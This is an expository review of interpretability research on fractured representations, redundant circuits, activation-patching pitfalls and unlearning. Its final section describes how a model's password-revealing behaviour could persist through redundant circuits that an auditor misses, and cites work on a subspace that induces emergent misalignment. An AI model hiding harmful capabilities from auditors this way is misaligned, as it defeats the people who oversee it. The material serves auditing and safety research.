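The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training a network towards a fixed objective, typically by gradient descent, tends to produce representations that are both fractured and entangled. The ideal alternative is a unified factored representation, which represents each concept once and keeps independent concepts apart.

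### Why the evolved networks might be better organised

Kumar and colleagues think the order in which features are discovered affects a network's internal structure. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before any image resembled a skull, and later versions inherited it. Gradient descent trained a network directly on the finished image, so that network could fit each side separately.

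In a 2011 experiment, Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of evolution as Picbreeder but made Picbreeder images the fixed target. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that having a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent, although size is only an indirect sign of fracture.

Selection may more simply explain why the networks respond differently to weight changes. Picbreeder created new pictures by randomly changing weights, and people chose among the results. A network whose picture turned to noise whenever a weight changed would have left few appealing descendants. Breeding therefore favoured the property that the weight tests measure, but the training loss did not. Kumar and colleagues reasonably see this adaptability as a benefit of open-ended search, but selection for it makes the weight tests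 an uneven comparison. This objection applies less to the neuron images, because the people choosing pictures never saw them.

### The evidence from large models

Some of the evidence about large models comes from inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4o could replace the numbers at chosen positions in a list but made mistakes when replacing words in a sentence. It could also draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Kumar and colleagues take these failures as signs that the models used separate mechanisms for the same operation.

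This is weak evidence, because a single counting mechanism could also fail if it received a poor representation of geese. The word task is also harder than the number task, since replacing "I" with "you" makes the next word, "am", ungrammatical. The evidence also comes from only a few trials on models that are now old.

GPT-4 didn't make GPT-3's counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues respond that more training may have unified the counting mechanism, or may only have covered more cases and left the mechanism fractured. If a fractured mechanism can still produce correct answers, behaviour alone can't refute the hypothesis that the mechanism is fractured.

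Studies of models' internal workings provide better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite a study of a transformer trained on Othello moves. The model tracked the board using many narrow rules, including one that applied only if a player had just moved to square A4 when B4 and C4 already held pieces. Other researchers found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, some of which work only for a certain range of numbers. These findings are evidence that some operations are fractured in some models, but they don't establish how common this is.

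### Objections to the comparison

The most obvious objection is that the networks are tiny and each draws only one picture. Kumar and colleagues reply that each pixel is a separate input, so the picture is the network's entire behaviour and is comparable to all of a language model's answers, not just one.

This reply is convincing for symmetry, because the training data contain a matching pixel on the right for nearly every pixel on the left. It is less convincing for the mouth and eyes, because the mouth never moves in the training data, so the network had no evidence that it could vary separately from the eyes. The network's failure to separate them is therefore little evidence about networks whose data do contain such variation. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on many skulls, and accept that it might then learn a unified representation.

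Another objection is that the evolved networks use an unusual mixture of activation functions, including a bell-shaped one, 2e^(−x²) − 1, that makes symmetry easy because it has the same value at x and −x. But the trained networks had the same mixture and didn't use it to build in symmetry. Networks that used only ReLU were disorganised too. Their neurons showed recognisable skulls covered in erratic fine patterns, which cancelled out in the output.

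The disorder could also come from looking at individual neurons instead of rotated directions, a choice that mattered in Saha and colleagues' networks. To check this, Kumar and colleagues redrew the trained skull network's activations along their principal components. The result looked slightly more orderly but nothing like the evolved network. They also changed weights along random directions, which is equivalent to rotating a layer at random and then changing one weight. Again, only the evolved network changed in sensible ways.

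The random directions are a weak test because, if only a few directions separated the parts of the skull, a random rotation would almost certainly miss them. Similarly, random maps failed where learned ones succeeded in Saha and colleagues' experiments. A better test would be to learn the rotation that best separates, for example, the mouth from the eyes.

Finally, Kumar and colleagues judged the quality of the representations mostly by eye. They chose weight changes that showed each network at its best, while trying to keep them representative. They also published the full set, which guards against cherry-picking, but readers still have to decide which changes look meaningful.

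### Attempts to measure fracture

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, replaced the human eye with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. They added noise to each nonzero weight in turn and asked the model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is

(number of weights that pass) / (number of nonzero weights).

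Trained networks scored zero on the skull, butterfly and apple pictures after any of three standard methods had removed some of their weights. Do and colleagues then removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer, and trained the networks further after each round. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left its remaining neurons more symmetric. Networks pruned this way scored above zero on all three pictures, although they had at least as many weights as those pruned by the standard methods. The score also depended on the number of layers, and the best number was different for each picture.

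The score measures robustness, not whether any weight controls something meaningful, such as the mouth. A weight that has no effect on the picture passes the test, and so might one whose effect another weight duplicates.

A network's output can be robust to weight changes without any weight clearly controlling a meaningful feature. For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with AI agents in place of human visitors, and the agents evolved a network that drew a rough skull. When its weights changed, the picture changed smoothly and usually still looked like a skull, but no weight clearly opened the mouth or closed an eye. The network would probably do well on Do and colleagues' score, even though it lacks the most striking feature of the original. Earle and colleagues caution that their skull differs from the human-evolved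 one and that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of open-ended search from that of the evolutionary algorithm.

Do and colleagues also argue that well-organised solutions make up a shrinking share of all solutions as networks get wider, which would mean that scale makes fracture more likely. Their figures for this share are inconsistent. For a task with three parts and a network of the ideal size, their formula gives at most 0.56, their table gives 0.0026, and they write that the share approaches 1. In small experiments, wider networks did produce well-organised solutions less often, but the test covered only individual neurons and would have missed parts that were separable after a rotation.

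### Training a second network to reward regularity

If fixed objectives cause fracture, changing the objective might reduce it. In *Are UFOs Real?*, which shares two authors with the original paper, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) add a reward for regular representations. They train the main network alongside a small autoencoder, called a unified factored organizer (UFO), which compresses the main network's activations into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Regular patterns, such as symmetric ones, should be easier to reconstruct than irregular ones.

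The main network minimises

L = L_task + λ · average of (r̂ − r)²,

where r is an activation, r̂ is its reconstruction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Sheppard and colleagues rescale the activations first so that the network can't reduce the penalty just by making them all smaller.

The autoencoder could also learn to reconstruct irregular patterns, which would remove the pressure on the main network to produce regular ones. To prevent this, the autoencoder learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best. In one butterfly experiment, these were the 25 per cent of pixels it reconstructed best for each neuron. The main network has to make the rest easier to reconstruct.

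The method has two versions. One compresses a single neuron's activations across all inputs, which for the butterfly reduces a 65,536-pixel image to two numbers. The other compresses a whole layer's activations on one input.

Both versions produced butterfly networks whose neurons were visibly more symmetric than those of a normally trained network. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the examples shown are successful ones. Both networks also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The version that compresses single neurons produced many redundant neurons with similar, regular images. Redundancy is part of what Kumar and colleagues mean by fracture, so a network with regular neurons can still lack a unified representation.

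### Faster grokking

For their quantitative test, Sheppard and colleagues used grokking, the delayed generalisation that Merrill and colleagues studied. The task was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For example, 1/2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and recorded when it first got at least 99 per cent of the other half right.

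With weight decay alone, this took a median of 98,000 steps over eight runs. The table shows the medians with an autoencoder added. "Selective" means that the autoencoder learned only from what it reconstructed best.

| What the autoencoder compressed | Selective | Learned from everything | Random and never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | only one run succeeded |
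| A layer's neurons on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |

The best version needed about a twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone. Without weight decay, it reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs didn't generalise within 4 million steps.

The controls support the selective method but make it less clear why it works. Compressing a whole layer made grokking two to three times faster even when the autoencoder was random and untrained. Some of the benefit may therefore come from limiting how many ways activations can vary, whether or not the autoencoder has learned what a regular representation looks like.

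The 12-fold figure also counts only the main network's training steps, and training the autoencoder adds computation to each step. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the autoencoder's settings by trial and error but chose a level of weight decay that gave reliable grokking at around 100,000 steps. A baseline tuned for speed might have narrowed the gap. They also didn't test whether the faster transformers had less fractured representations. The hypothesis predicts faster generalisation, but other explanations are possible.

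### Whether gradient descent is to blame

The butterfly results suggest that gradient descent itself is not the cause of the irregular structure. Networks with the same architecture, all trained by gradient descent, had more regular neurons with the autoencoder than without it. A loss that only measures errors in the picture doesn't favor a regular solution over an irregular one that fits equally well. Qian and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion, since gradient descent separated four functions once the loss included a suitable penalty.

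Kumar and colleagues had already limited their claim to "conventional" gradient descent, with a fixed architecture and a single objective. They expected evolution towards a fixed target to have similar problems. But they also suggested that an open-ended search like Picbreeder's might be needed to avoid fracture. The new results make it less likely that such a search is needed, but the question remains open because none of the trained networks matched the evolved butterfly.

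### How this fits with transformers that factor

Shai and colleagues trained transformers with gradient descent and no reward for regularity, and the transformers learned nearly separate subspaces for the five parts of their data. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, because the two groups of researchers studied different things.

The two studies differ most in their data. Shai and colleagues' five processes varied independently, so the transformers' data included many combinations of their states, while a picture network's data contain only one skull with one mouth. The measurements also differ, since Shai and colleagues looked for subspaces, while Kumar and colleagues mostly looked at single neurons and weights. A transformer with perfectly separate subspaces could still have neurons that look disorganised.

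Shai and colleagues' results are also evidence against only half of the hypothesis. Separate subspaces mean that the parts are not entangled, but a network factored in this way could still be fractured if it learned the same update rule twice, once for each of two parts.

Evidence from large language models is similarly mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite studies that found orderly, low-dimensional patterns for counting, days of the week and colours. They also cite a 2026 finding that GPT-5 became 18.3 per cent worse at following instructions after changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning. They suggest that how well models represent a topic may depend on how thoroughly the training data cover it. Kumar and colleagues likewise expect fracture to be worst where data are sparse.

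Researchers could therefore use sparse data to test the two views against each other. They could train an ordinary transformer on several independent processes, two of which are each in an unusual state 1 per cent of the time. Both would be in their unusual states together 0.01 per cent of the time. The unusual states should emit the same outputs as the ordinary ones but with different probabilities, so that no token is rare. The researchers would find the subspace for each process using common combinations of states. They would then test those subspaces when both processes are in their unusual states, by replacing the belief about one process and measuring the effect on predictions about the other.

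If transformers have a built-in tendency to factor, the same subspaces should work in the rare situation, and replacing one belief should leave predictions about the other process unchanged. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis predicts that the subspaces will work less well in the rare situation, because the network has learned separate rules for different situations, or that changing one belief will disturb the other. The network could show either problem and still predict almost perfectly on average, because the rare situation makes up little of the data.

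## Whether separated parts make a model easier to explain and change

If a trained model has separate parts, a researcher who wants to use them to explain the model has to find the right part and work out what it does. To change the model, the researcher also has to alter that part without damaging anything else. Experiments have found difficulties at each step, although one experiment also gives direct evidence that separation makes a model easier to change.

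### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

The XOR function takes two inputs, a and b, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Simpler logic gates can produce it in more than one way:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a).

A network could contain both versions. Suppose it has four neurons,

h₁ = a OR b, h₂ = a AND b, h₃ = a AND NOT b, h₄ = b AND NOT a,

and outputs 1 if h₁ − h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is above 0.5.

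| a and b | h₁ − h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two neurons compute XOR correctly without the others, and so do the last two. A researcher would say that the network uses the first formula or the second, depending on which pair they found. In all, six of the 16 subsets of neurons compute XOR.

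Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search almost completely. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, 85 different circuits reproduced the output perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, but this was ambiguous too. For example, a neuron whose value is a + b can be 0, 1 or 2. It looks like an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as "true", and like an AND gate if only 2 does. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations that were consistent from layer to layer.

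When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A language model performs far more tasks than an XOR network, so these counts may exaggerate the problem in larger models.

A language model can contain many different circuits that each perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". They learned masks over the connections between the model's components and penalised each search for reusing connections that earlier searches had chosen. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each had perfect accuracy with everything else switched off, but they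 shared only 96 connections. Twenty such circuits had 11 connections in common. The penalty explains little of this, because 20 circuits found without it shared only 20 connections.

Chen and colleagues argue that these alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally. Their results are stronger evidence that the search can find several different circuits than that all of them are active, because masks can also produce working subnetworks from random weights.

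Small groups of neurons show the same ambiguity. In a demonstration in Goodfire's essay on interpretable neurons, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changes its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) produced similar changes in three much smaller models by replacing the activations of groups of 12 neurons, then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The full group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, it contained two non-overlapping subsets that could each change the answer alone. This happened more often when the model had been less confident in its original answer.

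The circuit a search finds also depends on the analyst's choices. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether circuits could supply reliable evidence for this documentation. Mahale searched GPT-2 for the circuit behind the same sentence task, using thousands of combinations of published settings. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair shared 4 per cent of their connections.

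Mahale then summarised each circuit in a short statement of which layers it mainly uses and how many components it has. These statements differed for 73 per cent of pairs. The most common statement described many components in the early layers, and the next most common described a few components in the late layers. When only circuits of the same size were compared, the statements differed for 27 per cent of pairs, against 42 per cent for random circuits. The searches therefore found some real structure, but not enough for two competent analysts to count on reaching the same conclusion. The study covers only one model and one task.

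*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports that circuits found with two families of interventions largely overlapped. But it also points out that a circuit is only a set of components, so two analyses can find the same set without establishing what the components compute.

Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. For example, either XOR formula predicts the four-neuron network's answers perfectly. But someone who wants to remove XOR needs to know about both pairs of neurons, because deleting one leaves the other working.

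### When an intervention gives the wrong impression

A part can affect a behaviour without carrying the information it seems to carry. In another experiment, Yavuz gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But the preference hardly changed when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had on other capital questions. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they supplied a constant signal that the model needed, and Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

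Replacing activations with those from another input is called patching, and it has problems of its own when researchers apply it to a subspace. To patch along a single direction v of length 1, they replace the activations h with

h_new = h + ((h′ − h) · v) v,

where h′ is the activation vector from the other input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead with a network that simply copies its input x:

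h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The signal travels through h₃. The first neuron also carries x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in activations from x = 5 along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the output becomes the same as for x = 5. The difference between the two activation vectors is (4, 0, 4), so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the variation in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero, which no real input does. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output, but the result of patching along v could be mistaken for evidence that v carries the input.

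Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2, on the task of completing sentences with the right name. They used gradient descent to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent on average. Patching the entire layer, which includes that direction, slightly increased the preference, by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that the next weight matrix ignores, the reduction shrank to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with a reduction of 140.7 per cent before and 127.5 per cent after. (A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model came to prefer the wrong name.)

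Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue mainly that activations normally vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so even a correct direction may contain an ignored part. In the copying network, h₃ does carry the signal, but when they removed the ignored part of its direction, the patch moved the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. A test that removes this part would therefore wrongly reject h₃.

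That calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than before. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 for both h₃ and the misleading direction. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the two in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in such a simple case, because rotating the hidden layer can swap the roles of the two directions.

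Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The patch along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same signal, so one of them can matter without changing the final choice. The comparison with the whole layer is harder to dismiss, because it suggests the layer doesn't normally have the effect that the patch produced. However, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) observes that even the residual-stream direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state at the same place, so a learned direction can exaggerate a real effect.

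Some of this dispute is about whether an explanation should help researchers control a model or understand how it works. A direction that reliably changes the output is useful for control even if the model does not normally use it. To understand how the model works, a researcher has to know whether real inputs produce the same effect.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares an author with the reply, treats this as a general problem with interventions. Grant and colleagues tested three common methods and found that all of them pushed activations outside their natural range. This is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference. But in a small constructed network, a patch that appeared to confirm a hypothesis worked only by activating a neuron that was inactive for every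 natural input. The same patch could also seem safe in one context and cause an unexpected output in another. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem in a model with 7 billion weights by penalising patched activations that differed from natural ones. The patches remained just as accurate, although this doesn't guarantee that they avoid pathways that natural inputs don't use.

Probes can mislead in the opposite way, by finding information that a model has but doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that, in small transformers trained on sequences of brackets, a probe could decode a measure of distance using only a small subspace. Removing that subspace had little effect on accuracy, while removing a random one of the same size lowered accuracy substantially.

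### Removing biology from a language model

Changing a model successfully doesn't prove that the researcher has found the right part. Some methods replace a fact by making a small edit to one MLP layer, and earlier research found that this works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues suggest this happens because the edit can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They approximated these edits with changes along single directions. The changes had almost no effect after the researchers removed the part that the next weight matrix maps to zero.

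Researchers had long suspected that unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model, has more side effects when the unwanted knowledge is entangled with the rest. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested this by varying the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same.

They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up about 3.7 per cent of the text. In every layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They then used a method called Selective Gradient Masking, which treats text in three ways:

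- Biology articles update only the reserved weights.
- For a random 10 per cent of other text, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
- The remaining text updates all the weights as usual.

The six models used this method for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of their training steps, with ordinary training before that.

To measure separation, the researchers took 1,024 text samples from each pair of subject areas and averaged the final layer's activations over each sample. They then compared the two sets of points using three standard statistics. All three showed biology moving away from other subjects as the use of masking increased, with the largest jump between 40 and 60 per cent. As a control, they compared two groups of non-biology articles, one on subjects related to biology, such as medicine and chemistry. These groups also moved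 apart, possibly because the related articles contain some biology, but the shift was three to four times smaller.

The researchers then used three unlearning methods to try to remove biology knowledge from every model. They didn't delete the reserved weights or use their location to guide the unlearning. They measured damage by how much worse each model became at predicting retained text, and compared the models at the point where their loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

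| Method | How it removes biology | Damage in the most separated models |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Trains the model to predict biology text badly and other text well | About 4 times lower |
| Representation misdirection | Pushes activations on biology text in random directions and holds others in place | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | Moves the weights away from their original values while training on other text | About 1.3 times lower |

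For weight divergence, the differences from the model trained without masking were small enough for the error ranges to overlap. For representation misdirection, damage was tiny in every model, and the model with 20 per cent masking did about as well as the most separated ones.

Related subjects are a harder test because the unlearning methods did nothing to protect them. With weighted gradient ascent, the damage was again about four times as large in the least separated model as in the most separated ones. With weight divergence, the models ranked in the same order, but their error ranges overlapped. Representation misdirection produced no clear order.

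This is good evidence that models trained to keep biology separate are easier to change, but separation may not be the only cause. The training method also concentrates biology in particular weights, and Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that it may have altered other properties. They trained only one model at each level of masking, so the error ranges cover variation between unlearning runs but not between training runs. Because the separation was trained in, the experiment shows that it is useful but not that it occurs naturally. The same is true of the smaller circuits in models that Golechha and colleagues trained to cluster.

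Ordinary models seem harder to change without side effects. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) removed 100 sets of Wikipedia passages, each set about one topic, from models with 7 and 8 billion weights. In the harshest setting for Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original level on the targeted passages, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic, and 2.4 times on different topics. Accuracy on questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively. The unlearning method used in this setting does nothing to protect other knowledge, so some of the damage may not come from entanglement. Two gentler methods did much less damage, but in the same pattern.

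Su and colleagues could partly predict the damage in advance from features of the texts, such as how similar the targeted and retained passages were. Someone planning to remove knowledge could therefore identify risky cases without first finding a subnetwork.

### What an auditor can conclude

Suppose an auditor finds a subnetwork that appears to make a model reveal passwords. If the subnetwork still produces this behaviour with the rest of the model switched off, its weights can produce it on their own, at least on the prompts tested. Running the search on random weights would help show whether the capability came from training. If removing the subnetwork stops the behaviour and removing similar parts does not, the model probably depends on the subnetwork for those prompts. Yavuz's experiment is a reason to also replace the subnetwork's activations with those from other prompts, to check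 that it carries relevant information rather than a constant signal.

None of this rules out another source of the behaviour. The model might reveal passwords in response to either of two phrases, using a different part for each. If the auditor tests only prompts with the first phrase, removing the part that responds to it will stop every failure the auditor sees but leave the second part intact. Similarly, in Elhelo and colleagues' experiments, removing the parts a model used to give a fact in one question format left it able to give that fact in others. A network with redundant copies of a concept could also keep using one after the auditor removes another.

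Removing one circuit can even stop a behaviour while leaving most of an alternative circuit in place. When Chen and colleagues removed the first of their two GPT-2 circuits, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. It isn't clear how much further training the second circuit would need to work again.

Testing parts one at a time can hide their importance. Chen and colleagues found three connections that could do the task alone with 86.7 per cent accuracy. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent.

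Adding a part has similar limits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that begin to behave badly in general after narrow fine-tuning. It reports that adding activity in one subspace to an untouched model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 45.4 per cent, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect. The subspace can therefore cause the behaviour, but the study couldn't determine whether the unexplained misalignment came through other routes or reflected a weaker intervention.

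An auditor can look for other sources of a capability by repeating the search with the known parts excluded and by testing a wider range of prompts. If the search finds a second working subnetwork, removing the first was not enough to remove the capability. If it finds nothing, another subnetwork may still exist. When Chen and colleagues excluded the three important connections from their search, they found no circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy. But when they split the task into two sentence patterns, according to which name came first, they found accurate circuits for both without any of the three. The first search's failure therefore didn't show that the model needed those connections to do the task.
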